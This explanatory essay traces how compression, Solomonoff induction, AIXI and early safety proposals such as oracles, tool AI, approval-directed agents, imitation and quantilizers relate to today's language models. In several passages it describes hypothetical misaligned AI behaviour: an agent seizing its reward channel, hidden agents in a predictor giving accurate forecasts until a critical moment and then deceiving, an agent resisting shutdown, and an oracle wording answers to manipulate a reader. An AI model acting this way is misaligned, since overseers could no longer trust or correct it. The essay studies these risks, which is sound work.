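A compressor saves space by giving shorter codes to likelier data. The ideal code for an outcome with probability *p* takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, which is also a language model's penalty for that outcome in training. A text of three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 therefore takes 6 bits.

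Arithmetic coding turns predictions into a code. The sender and the receiver run the same predictor and start with the interval from 0 to 1. The sender divides the interval among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, keeps the actual token's piece, and divides that piece in the same way for the next token. If the predictor gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final piece has length 1/64. Each binary digit that the sender transmits halves the interval, so about 6 digits identify the piece. The receiver repeats the divisions to recover the tokens.

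A compressor can also serve as a predictor. If it needs 3 bits to encode one continuation of a text and 5 bits to encode another, it in effect assigns the first four times the probability of the second. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) describes how to turn a predictor into a compressor and vice versa, and reports that large language models were competitive with standard compressors even on images and audio, which they had never trained on.

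The receiver needs the predictor as well as the code. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that a strict count should therefore include the bits that encode the model's parameters, which training loss leaves out. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so GPT-3 would save space only on an enormous body of text.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

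In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop at which AI began as a field, described a predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data. Solomonoff induction gives a string of data *x* the weight

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

*U* is a universal computer, which can run any program. The sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 2<sup>−10</sup>, the chance of producing it by tossing a coin ten times, so short programs count for far more than long ones. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the weight of *x* followed by 1, divided by the weight of *x*.

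Suppose the data is 010101 and only two programs produce it. A 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 13-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. The alternating program has eight times the weight of the other, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9. If a 1 appears instead, the alternating program is permanently ruled out.

Solomonoff proved that this predictor quickly learns any source that a computer could simulate. Let μ be the true source, which may be partly random, and let *K*(μ) be the length of the shortest program that describes it. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, give the result in a form equivalent to this:

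$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{a}\big(M(a \mid x_{<t})-\mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

The left side is the sum of the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities over an infinite sequence. If the source has a 1,000-bit description, the total is at most 693, so the error per prediction must shrink towards zero.

The reason is easiest to see when the source is not random. The programs' weights add up to at most 1, and the predictor guesses whichever bit the programs with more total weight output next. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is *N* bits long and keeps its weight of 2<sup>−*N*</sup> throughout, so the predictor can make at most *N* wrong guesses.

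No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without printing anything more. No general method can distinguish such a program from one that is merely slow, so nobody can know that they have found every program that belongs in the sum. A computer can approximate the sum by limiting the length and running time of the programs, and the approximation improves as the limits rise, but no one can calculate how far it is from the true sum. The weights also depend on the choice of *U*, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another.

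### From prediction to AIXI

Solomonoff's predictor only watches. In 2000, Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined it with decision theory to define an ideal agent, AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simplified version in one line. In cycle *k*, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

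The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is Solomonoff's, except that each program *q* takes the agent's actions *a* as input and returns observations *o* and rewards *r*. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life in cycle *m*. The maximisations select the best action at each step, and the sums between them average over the environment's possible responses, much as a chess program looks ahead through moves and replies. AIXI is uncomputable too, because it contains Solomonoff's sum.

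One part of this formula is for prediction, and the rest is for choosing actions. A LessWrong commenter later attributed the same separation, between a picture of the world and a way of making decisions, to agent-foundations research.

Hutter wrote in 2012 that the theory of universal prediction was "essentially closed" for cases where the predictor does not affect what it predicts. Much about AIXI was still unproven, so theorists looking for open problems had good reason to turn to agents. Practical work also focused on agents. A computable approximation of AIXI learned Pac-Man, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker without being given the rules, and Hutter hoped that a single algorithm would learn hundreds of arcade games. He also imagined a robot with an AIXI brain, which would have to learn language from scratch along with vision and movement.

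### What the 2014 agenda took from the theory

Soares and Fallenstein valued Solomonoff's work because it defines what it means to reason well about an unknown world. It specifies which worlds are possible (all those that a program can compute), which are more likely (the simpler ones), and how to score a reasoner (by how well it predicts its next observation). Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally exact definition for an agent in the real world, and saw two obstacles.

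An agent has to act as well as predict. AIXI does both, but it receives its reward through its observations. An agent that is very good at maximising this reward would probably seize control of the channel that delivers it, instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

The other obstacle was that Solomonoff's predictor is outside the world and receives bits from it, while a real agent is part of the world it tries to understand. The predictor could not represent a world that contained itself, because it considers only computable worlds and is not computable. Soares and Fallenstein called the missing theory for agents inside their world "naturalized induction". It would have to specify which environments contain the agent, what makes one of them simpler than another, and how to score the agent's predictions.

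Both obstacles are serious for an agent, but pretraining on text comes close to the simplified setting that Soares and Fallenstein wanted to move beyond. The text already exists when training begins, the network predicts it one token at a time, and its predictions can't change what comes next. Solomonoff's original problem therefore fits the training of GPT-2 better than it fits the situation of a robot. This is less true over several generations of models, since what one model writes may end up in the training text of another.

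### Logical induction

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited computing time. In September 2016, two months after the last of the three agendas, MIRI published its main result on reasoners with limited computing time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) shows how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Soares and Taylor, each first author on one of MIRI's two agendas, were two of the paper's five authors.

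Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about facts that follow logically from what is already known. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. A person who has not calculated the digit should give 7 a probability of about 10%.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. The traders are all the buying and selling strategies that a reasonably fast program can compute. If the market kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents for distant digits of π, a trader could sell a share each time and make an average profit of 40 cents a share, because only about a tenth of the shares would pay out. A market is a "logical inductor"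 if no trader who risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from it.

To build such a market, the algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, adding more each day. It then finds prices at which this combined trader would not buy or sell, and publishes them as the day's probabilities. Traders that detect a pattern in which claims turn out to be true move the prices to match it, often long before a proof is available.

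The 2014 agenda had called for probabilities of this kind because an agent that is part of its world must judge its own plans and its successors' behaviour without being able to work out every consequence of what it knows. Logical inductors can also assign sensible probabilities to statements about their own probabilities while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

By late 2016, MIRI had a computable algorithm, the logical inductor, that given enough time also predicts sequences of data at least as well as Solomonoff induction, MIRI's uncomputable standard. But Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it wastes computation and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. MIRI was working hard on prediction with limited resources in 2016, but this result did not show what a neural network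 could learn from text in a month.

### Mahoney's argument and the Hutter Prize

Other people who took the theory seriously did apply it to text. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) credits Matt Mahoney, a researcher on data compression, with proposing text compression as a test of intelligence in 1999. His case depends on a simple fact about conditional probability:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \frac{P(\text{question followed by answer})}{P(\text{question})}$$

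A program that could compute the probability of every possible conversation could answer any question by sampling a reply from these probabilities. A judge could not distinguish its replies from a person's, so it would pass the Turing test. A compressor needs the same probabilities to give every text the shortest possible code, so optimal text compression must require whatever understanding conversation requires. This argument, published 17 years before *Concrete Problems*, comes very close to describing a chatbot made from a language model.

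In 2006 Hutter launched a contest, now known as the Hutter Prize, for compressing a 100-megabyte sample of Wikipedia. He explained that the ability to compress well is closely related to the ability to predict well and "ultimately to act intelligently", and that the contest replaces the slippery concept of intelligence with a file size. A program would have to "understand" the human knowledge in an encyclopedia to compress it as far as possible.

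Anyone interested in AIXI had probably heard of the Hutter Prize, so the idea that predicting text leads to understanding was available to MIRI well before 2014. However, Mahoney's argument applies to an ideal compressor, and a real one can save much space through shortcuts such as learning the layout of Wikipedia pages. The winning programs of the first ten years combined many simple statistical models and showed no sign of general intelligence.

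The prize's rules also favoured small programs, because the size of the decompression program counts towards the total. This stops entrants from hiding knowledge inside it. GPT-3's parameters would take up about 3,500 times as much space as the original file. The contest therefore encouraged people to think of text prediction as a measure of intelligence, but gave them no reason to train a huge network on all the text they could find.

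### Hypotheses with goals of their own

In November 2016 Paul Christiano asked what Solomonoff induction would really predict. His blog post "What does the universal prior actually look like?" supposes that someone uses it to make important decisions and has unlimited computation. He argued roughly as follows:

1. Some of the short programs in Solomonoff's sum simulate whole universes with simple laws.
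2. Intelligent beings with goals of their own evolve in some of these universes.
3. Some of these beings realise that predictors elsewhere run programs like the one they live in, and that whatever they write in a certain place will count as a prediction.
4. They predict accurately for as long as it takes to gain weight. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they give whichever one suits their goals.

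This matters only if their program has a good share of the weight. An honest program has to describe the laws of our universe and then where in it the data comes from, such as the camera and the time, which may take many bits. Christiano argued that the beings could save some of these bits by working out for themselves which data streams people are likely to base important decisions on. If their program were 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it would have 1,024 times the weight.

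One reply is that Solomonoff's bound still holds. The predictor never rules out the correct program, so the beings can mislead it only a limited number of times before it discards their programs. But the bound limits the number and size of the errors, not the harm they cause, and a single wrong prediction at a critical moment could do serious harm.

Another reply is that beings in a different universe might not know enough to succeed. They would have to guess which universal computer the predictor uses, since that choice determines the weights. Enough of them would also have to care about influencing worlds they will never see. Nobody can calculate the weights, so it is hard to judge how likely this is.

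The most practical reply is that no real predictor would have enough computing power to simulate a universe. Researchers have proposed versions of Solomonoff induction that penalise slow programs, and any neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each prediction. This constraint probably defeats the argument as applied to systems like GPT-3, though a network could still contain something that pursues goals without simulating a universe around it.

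Christiano's post came too late to explain why the agendas gave predictive models so little space, but it illustrates how safety researchers approached the subject. Even when he considered a system that only made predictions, he was concerned with the agents that might be inside it.

### Networks trained towards universal prediction

Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since tested whether ordinary neural networks can move towards Solomonoff's ideal. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps and trained networks to predict the output. If a network learned perfectly from unlimited data of this kind, and the limits on the programs were gradually removed, its predictions would converge on Solomonoff's.

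Larger networks predicted better. The largest transformers and LSTMs matched the best possible predictor in a separate test on random sources for which that predictor is known. Training on random programs helped transformers slightly with unrelated tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but transformers did badly on sequences four times as long as those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that one could see language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt as "a rough approximation" of Solomonoff induction, but they do not claim to have shown this.

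Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, tested a similar approach on real text. He passed random characters through LSTMs with random parameters, which adds structure to the noise, and trained transformers to predict the results. The training used about 20 million such sequences and no human writing. Bloem then tested the transformers on the Wikipedia file from the original Hutter Prize. They did much better than the 8 bits per character of random guessing, and beat a simple statistical model that had the same context to learn from. Larger transformers did better than smaller ones.

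Bloem then trained one of these networks on Wikipedia, and it reached roughly the same final performance as a network trained from scratch, after about a million fewer training sequences. It had learned something about structure in general from its earlier training, as one would expect from the theory. But the networks failed at some very simple tasks, such as predicting six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse, and Bloem concedes that calling his method "universal" is a slight overstatement.

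Solomonoff's guarantee covers only the ideal predictor, so it matters how much of it survives when a network is merely close. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors whose total loss exceeds the ideal by at most η bits, on average over the sources in training. For a particular source μ, the total squared error can be as large as

$$O\left(K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}\right)$$

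If the excess loss is a hundredth of a bit and the source has a 30-bit description, then, ignoring constant factors, the ideal predictor's error is at most 30, but the approximate predictor's could exceed 10 million.

Li and Teng show how this can happen. They take an opening to which the ideal predictor assigns a very low probability, *q*, and replace the next *N* predictions after it with coin tosses. Because the opening is rare, this adds at most *qN* bits to the average loss. But for a source that always begins that way, all *N* predictions are bad. When Li and Teng instead average over all sources, weighted by how common they are in training, the extra error is only of order η. A good approximate predictor can therefore do well on most inputs and still fail badly on rare ones.

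*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) analyses a further problem for agents. An agent that plans with an approximate predictor chooses which situations it will face, and tends to choose those where the predictor is too optimistic. In the worst case, this multiplies the extra error by a factor that depends on how rarely the training data covered the agent's actions. A system that only predicts avoids this factor, which suggests useful approximations of Solomonoff induction should be easier to build than useful approximations of AIXI.

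### What the theory gave MIRI reason to expect

The ignored-evidence explanation is right that the theory implies an ideal predictor of human text would be highly capable. MIRI's researchers could have seen this without GPT-3, since Mahoney had already published a version of the argument.

But nobody could have derived from the theory how well a real network would predict. Even Solomonoff's bound may be useless at a realistic scale. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and the squared error on each can be at most 2, so the total cannot exceed 600 billion. If the shortest description of whatever produces human text has a billion bits, the bound limits the average error to about 0.002 per token, which is very low. If it has a trillion bits, the bound is about 690 billion, which is above the maximum possible error and so rules out nothing. No one knows which figure is closer. Li and Teng's worst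 case shows that being close to the ideal on average guarantees even less about any particular source.

The theory also has no bearing on whether gradient descent would find a good predictor, or whether text prediction would produce general ability sooner than reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) notes that Sutskever used compression in 2023 to explain the success of unsupervised learning, but he gave this explanation after the success had occurred.

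The agent-frame explanation better accounts for what MIRI did with the theory. The obstacles that Soares and Fallenstein saw were good reasons to study agents, but they did not require ignoring the predictor.

MIRI's researchers could even have run a small experiment, training LSTMs, which were standard in 2016, on the output of random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues published such an experiment in 2024, using both LSTMs and transformers, and describe their work as the first to train networks on such data.

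## Safety writers who came close to predictive and imitative AI before 2017

Between 2012 and 2016, several people who worried about advanced AI described systems that would answer questions, make predictions or copy a person instead of pursuing goals of their own. A chatbot built on a language model does a little of each. Five features of today's language models help to show how close these writers came:

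- They learn by predicting data.
- The data is a huge amount of material that many people produced for other reasons.
- Most of it is text, and the models answer in text.
- A single model can do a great variety of tasks.
- The models improve when developers add data, parameters and computation.

### Oracles

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute defined an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They asked whether this restriction would make a superintelligent system safe and examined ways to control one. They found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design.

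Bostrom suggested in an early mailing list post that a wise user could ask an oracle how to make later steps in AI development safer. He also thought it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions than to persuade them to build a friendly AI that would transform the world.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared oracles and genies with two other designs. A sovereign acts on broad, long-term aims without waiting for commands, and a tool is software without goals, like most programs today. He doubted that tools would stay harmless. To solve hard problems, a tool might have to search through a vast number of possible solutions, and a powerful search could find one that its makers never intended. Armstrong, in *AI safety*, a set of slides on proposed solutions and their flaws, also raised the possibility that a tool would turn into a maximiser. (Christiano's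 2016 argument about agents inside a predictor is a close relative of this worry.)

The definition of an oracle covers what the system outputs but not how it learned. An oracle can answer questions on any subject, so it is general. It would probably use text, though it could also reply with a number or a blueprint. The definition doesn't include learning by prediction, bulk human data or improvement with scale. This is why janus could later complain that calling GPT an oracle explains little about it.

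### Karnofsky's tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend giving money to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. One of his objections was that the institute neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Holden Karnofsky had a tool in mind, and he thought the literature on oracles was about an agent with a drive of its own that people hoped to contain in a box.

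His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick the user, who can change the settings or ignore the result. In a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, Karnofsky wrote a short program to show how a very intelligent version might work:

1. The user says what they want, and the program turns this into a way of scoring outcomes.
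2. For each possible action, a prediction function forecasts the outcome, using a fixed set of data larger than any human could process.
3. The program scores the outcomes and keeps the best action.
4. It reports this action to the user, with forecasts for its various parts.

An agent would go through the same steps but carry out the action instead of reporting it. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always leave out this last step, because they can with most existing software.

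Step 2, written in 2012, comes close to pretraining because it combines a general predictor with more data than a person could read. But Karnofsky pictured the predictor as a human ability running on better hardware, and he did not describe any training or specify that the data would be human writing. Text plays a minor part, in that the system has to understand what a speaker wants and he counted Siri and Watson among existing tools. He implied that more data and better hardware would make the system stronger than a person, which is a loose version of improvement with scale.

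The rest of the program is less like a language model. Karnofsky expected a tool to list actions and their scores in a form that people could inspect. GPT-3 computes a probability for every possible next token, but these probabilities score pieces of text rather than actions and their outcomes, and people cannot tell from them why one continuation scored higher than another.

Karnofsky also forecast how AGI would work, which few others in this debate did. He wrote that a tool ought to be "our default picture" of AGI, because practically all software already worked that way and was becoming intelligent in new domains. He complained that the institute's publications simply assumed AGI would have a central utility function, a measure of how much it values each outcome.

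Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, read a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints, including the one about tools, were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing. So two years before its first agenda, MIRI knew it owed readers an account of capable systems that are not agents. This is some of the best evidence for the agent-frame explanation.

### Yudkowsky's reply

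Eliezer Yudkowsky answered later that year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that the proposal sounds simple only because it is stated in English. The program would need to understand what the user wants, model the world, find good plans without checking every possible one, and explain them. Karnofsky had not shown how any of these parts would work, and an agent would need the same parts. He concluded that the people who could make an agent safe would also be the right people to build a tool.

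Explaining a plan may be especially hard. If the system recommends a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted and would have to trust the answer. Asking for answers that people can understand creates new problems, because the system then has to choose words for their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will certainly die soon, which leads him to kill himself, and this gets rid of the disease at no cost.

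This example is a good objection to Karnofsky's program, but it does not apply to a base model, which produces words based on how likely they are to come next in a text, regardless of what a reader will do afterwards. It becomes more relevant once developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the brain had one simple "predictive algorithm" that people could copy and speed up. He argued that it took decades of mathematics and computing to find a way to solve any Rubik's Cube in 20 moves or fewer, which nobody could have done with the brain's native planning ability. A system that outdid humanity at such problems would have to invent and code its own algorithms. He was right that Karnofsky's prediction function concealed most of the difficulty, but he considered only a predictor copied from the brain, not what a network could learn from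 training on Karnofsky's enormous dataset.

He also gave counterexamples to the forecast. Cars adjust their fuel mix without consulting the driver, factory robots carry out movements rather than suggesting them, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Asking a person for approval is often impractical or adds too little.

### Pressure on tools to become agents

Gwern Branwen argued in his 2016 essay on tool AIs that agents would outcompete tools for two reasons. The first was economic. A company whose system acts immediately will beat a company whose system waits for a person to approve each step. The second was that acting makes a system more intelligent. The methods that train a system to choose actions in the world can also train it to choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, and when to look something up or run another program. A tool that only makes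 predictions about the data it receives has none of these advantages.

Branwen's argument was about which design would succeed, regardless of safety. He predicted that tools would not last, because their owners would gain by turning them into agents. This is a good description of what companies did with language models once the models were good enough. But his argument is compatible with a predictor being the first system with broad abilities and agents being built from it afterwards, although the essay's emphasis on reinforcement learning would not have led a reader to expect that order.

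### Christiano on approval

Paul Christiano came closer to how developers now train language models. In essays from 2014 onwards, he described an "approval-directed" agent, which estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

Taylor and colleagues explained that one could train an approval-directed agent by having a person evaluate its actions and having it learn to predict those evaluations. They pointed to TAMER, a 2009 method in which a learner pursues a trainer's short-term approval. An approval-directed agent would weigh the long-term consequences of its actions only to the extent that its overseer did. For example, an ordinary RL agent whose task is to make sandwiches has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot make sandwiches when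 it is off. An approval-directed agent would expect a low rating for resisting, so it would not resist.

Christiano argued that the system could begin with a rough idea of what its overseer wants. It would need only a vague understanding of people to know that they would not approve of being killed. A system that was slightly wrong about its overseer's wishes would still ask questions and avoid manipulation, so the overseer would have a chance to correct it.

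The main difficulty is that the overseer must be able to judge the actions. Christiano hoped to solve this by having the system help its overseers during training, so that their judgement would improve as the system improved.

Approval-directed training resembles the last stage of the modern pipeline more than pretraining, because InstructGPT's reward model also learned to predict human judgements. The scheme predicts only ratings, which people have to produce specially, whereas pretraining learns from a mass of existing data. It is general, since it applies to actions of every kind, but it has no particular connection with text. Christiano wanted it to stay safe as systems became more capable, which is different from claiming that more data and computation would make them more capable.

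### Christiano on imitation

Imitation removes the ratings and gives the system the objective of doing what a trusted person would have done, given some time to think. Taylor and colleagues cite Christiano's argument that, if the system did this correctly, the outcome would be no worse than if the trusted person had the system's abilities. The system has to predict a person's behaviour and then behave that way. It would be trained on the behaviour of one chosen person, not of millions of strangers. The approach is as general as the person is, but again it has no special connection with text, and Christiano did not suggest that it would improve with scale.

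He also objected to it because a perfect copy can only do what the person could have done, while an overseer can often recognise a good answer they could not have written.

An imperfect copy also may not be just a slightly worse version of the original. For example, a person who knows the combination of a safe enters it at once. An imitator without the combination can predict only that the person would confidently enter some number, so it confidently enters a guess. A system with the goal of opening the safe would look for the combination. Language models later had much the same fault. The network that placed Hever Castle on Long Beach had learned the style of confident sentences about places but not the facts.

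### MIRI's robust human imitation

MIRI made imitation one of the eight topics of its July 2016 agenda. Taylor and colleagues imagined a system that learns from a large corpus of questions a particular person has answered, and then has to answer questions in ordinary language the way that person would. They asked for an objective that always gives a better imitation a better score, and for a statistical guarantee that the system would eventually give good answers robustly.

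One of the two methods they considered was a generative adversarial network, in which a second system would have to tell the imitator's answers from the person's. If the second system can judge grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical answers that may be wrong. In a talk that MIRI later published, Jessica Taylor asked how much smarter than the imitator the second system would have to be. If it were less intelligent than the imitator, the imitator could do very unhuman things too subtly for the second system to detect.

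The other method was the variational autoencoder, which learns to generate an answer from a hidden code and to recover the code from the answer. Taylor and colleagues called it particularly promising but noted that it can efficiently imitate only "reversible" ways of producing an answer. Picking two large primes and writing down their product is not reversible, because no known method can quickly recover the primes from the product.

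Language modelling already offered an objective of the kind they wanted. Suppose the person gives answer *y* to a question with probability *p*(*y*), and the system assigns it probability *q*(*y*). The system's average penalty in bits is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

*H*(*p*) measures how unpredictable the person is, and the system cannot change it. *D*(*p*‖*q*) measures how far the system's probabilities are from the person's, and is zero only when they match exactly. If someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, a system that assigns "yes" a probability of 80% has an average penalty of 0.72 bits. The penalty would be 1 bit at 50% and 0.92 bits at 95%. A program can score a long answer in the same way by adding the penalties for its tokens, without a second system to judge it.

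Taylor and colleagues may have had a good reason to want more than a low average penalty. They had in mind guarantees such as "the system makes zero significant mistakes" after a certain period, which a low average penalty cannot provide. A system that imitated the person perfectly 99.9% of the time and gave a disastrous answer the rest of the time would have an average penalty at most 0.0015 bits above the minimum. But adversarial networks and autoencoders gave no such guarantee either, so the wish for one doesn't explain why the agenda discussed them and not next-word prediction.

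They also doubted that imitation would work for hard tasks, such as designing a new type of jet engine or answering questions about topology. To imitate an engineer, a system might need a detailed psychological model of that engineer, which could be much harder to learn than engineering.

That worry is sensible when the goal is to copy one person exactly, but it matters less for a model that learns from what millions of people have written, because such a model can be useful without matching any one of them. The worry also leaves out the supply of data. People had written an enormous amount that a system could learn to predict, but nobody had a reward that would teach a system engineering in general.

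Robust human imitation has more in common with a chatbot than the other proposals do. It works in text and learns to reproduce human answers from a large corpus, though one person would have to write all the answers. It takes questions on any subject, but Taylor and colleagues were unsure how far its abilities would extend. They expected imitation to get harder as the tasks did, and did not discuss whether a larger system with more data would solve this.

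### Quantilizers

Another MIRI proposal combined imitation with the pursuit of a goal. In November 2015 MIRI announced a paper by Taylor on "quantilizers", a safer alternative to systems that maximise an objective. A maximiser trying to make money on the stock market might crash the market by accident, because its objective does not include that harm.

Bostrom had suggested a system that stops at a good enough result. Taylor and colleagues described a flaw that Bostrom himself acknowledged. If a system must have a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which meets the requirement.

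A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives a probability to each possible action. It ranks the actions by how well they achieve the goal and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. Suppose the base distribution consists of 10,000 equally likely plans of the kind human traders make, and the most profitable one would crash the market.

| System | How it chooses a plan | Chance of a crash |
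|---|---|---|
| Imitator | At random from all 10,000 plans | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 10% | At random from the best 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 1% | At random from the best 100 | 1% |
| Maximiser | The most profitable plan | 100% |

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the base distribution. So if *c* is any harm that the goal leaves out, measured as a cost that is never negative,

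$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

This holds even if nobody anticipated the harm. The approach's weakness is the base distribution. As Taylor and colleagues explained, a random action from it has to be safe, yet a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to do the job. These requirements conflict when the job is hard. Choosing from the top 1% adds only about 6.6 bits of selection (log<sub>2</sub> 100), so the base distribution must already contain nearly all the system's competence.

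A model of human behaviour is an obvious candidate for the base distribution, and pretrained language models later provided one for text. If a developer asks a language model for 100 answers and keeps the one that a scoring program rates highest, the procedure is close to a quantilizer with *q* = 1%. This makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as it was in a single sample.

But Taylor's definition takes the base distribution as given. It allows for a learned model of human data without requiring one, so quantilizers only partly match on prediction and on data. They are general, since the actions can be of any kind, and they are not specific to text. They also don't improve with scale in the relevant sense, because the method has no way to improve the base distribution.

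### Dewey's review

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, reviewed MIRI's theoretical research in 2017, just after the period of the three agendas. He gave it about a 10% chance of being very helpful to people building safe AI. He first lowered his estimate to about 20% because he doubted the research would apply to early advanced systems and because it lacked strong advocates among AI researchers. He then halved it because he thought another approach, which he called learning to reason from humans, was more promising.

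Dewey proposed training a system directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. He based the idea heavily on Christiano's writing. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed. He thought the approach fitted the AI research of the time so well that he would be very surprised if it did not apply to early advanced systems. He also didn't think it was many orders of magnitude harder than what AI could already learn.

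This recommendation was also a forecast, and a fairly good one, since language models do learn from human demonstrations and human approval. However, Dewey did not say that the demonstrations would be text or that there would be a huge number of them, and he did not expect the system's general ability to come from predicting them. He did mention a recurrent network that learns to predict future inputs, but only to argue that describing it as an approximation of Solomonoff induction might not help anyone understand it.

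### Comparing the proposals

In the table, "No" includes features that a writer left open.

| Proposal | Learns by predicting | Bulk human data | Text | General | Improves with scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle AI (2012, 2014) | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Karnofsky's tool AI (2012) | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Approval-directed agents (2014) | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
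| Christiano on imitation (2015) | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Quantilizers (2015) | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Robust human imitation (2016) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Learning to reason from humans (2017) | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No |

Generality is the easiest feature to explain, because these writers were only interested in systems that could do almost anything. They mostly assumed that someone would build such a system and asked how to direct its abilities, so they had little reason to discuss scale or to consider that the abilities might come from many people's data. In 2016, experiments also offered less evidence for scale than for any other feature, which gives some support to the limited-evidence explanation.

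The table gives less support to the strongest version of the agent-frame explanation, since safety writers had categories for systems that are not agents and argued about them for years. But they often thought of these systems as agents under restraint, as Karnofsky noticed.

### Safe designs and likely designs

Most of these writers asked which design would be safe, and few asked which would arrive first. Yudkowsky defended his institute's silence about tool AI by listing other proposals it would also have had to discuss, such as Ray Kurzweil's proposal to merge people with machines and Jürgen Schmidhuber's to build AIs that value a certain kind of complexity. He argued that tools were not an obvious solution. He gave only one paragraph, about what most software does, to the separate question of whether they were a likely development.

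Karnofsky, Branwen and Dewey are exceptions, and Christiano is a partial one, since he preferred to work on techniques that already existed. Taylor's method of imagining more powerful versions of current systems could also have produced a forecast. In the talk MIRI published, she did this by supposing that scores on existing machine-learning tasks would keep rising. Language modelling was one of those tasks, and its scores were improving quickly. Applying her method to language modelling would have raised the question of what a system with very low perplexity could do.

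By 2016, safety writers had recognized several important flaws in predictive and imitative AI, including that oracles can mislead people and that imitators fail when they fall short of the original. They treated these flaws mainly as reasons not to rely on such designs. A designer could respond to the flaws by looking for a better idea, but anyone who expected companies to build these systems anyway had a reason to study the flaws more closely.

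## Language models described as simulators rather than agents

In the September 2022 essay "Simulators", janus complained that GPT, meaning any transformer trained to predict the next token, fits none of the older safety categories.

### The neglected limit

Safety researchers had thought hard about what RL would produce if it worked extremely well, namely a powerful agent pursuing its reward, but janus complained that hardly anyone had asked the same question about self-supervised learning. If a language model's loss kept falling, the model would eventually have to learn every pattern in text, including the reasoning and plans that people write down. Users could then have it run working simulations of real and fictional people.

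janus allowed that this might fail in two ways. Some of the necessary predictions might be too hard for any larger version of current methods, or text might contain too little information to make them.

janus argued that this limit had been neglected, noting that even *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, the 2016 paper by Jozefowicz and colleagues, did not consider it. janus knew of no explicit discussion of it before GPT, but Matt Mahoney had discussed it explicitly in his 1999 argument about text compression. The complaint is fairer when applied to safety researchers, since none of their proposals before 2017 combined a large amount of human text with the expectation that larger models would do better.

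### Why the older categories fit GPT badly

Nobody acts on GPT's predictions during pretraining, so training never favours a prediction because of what the prediction causes. Pretraining therefore gives GPT no reason to make text more predictable, to improve itself or to stop people from switching it off, although an agent that valued accurate predictions would have reasons to do all three.

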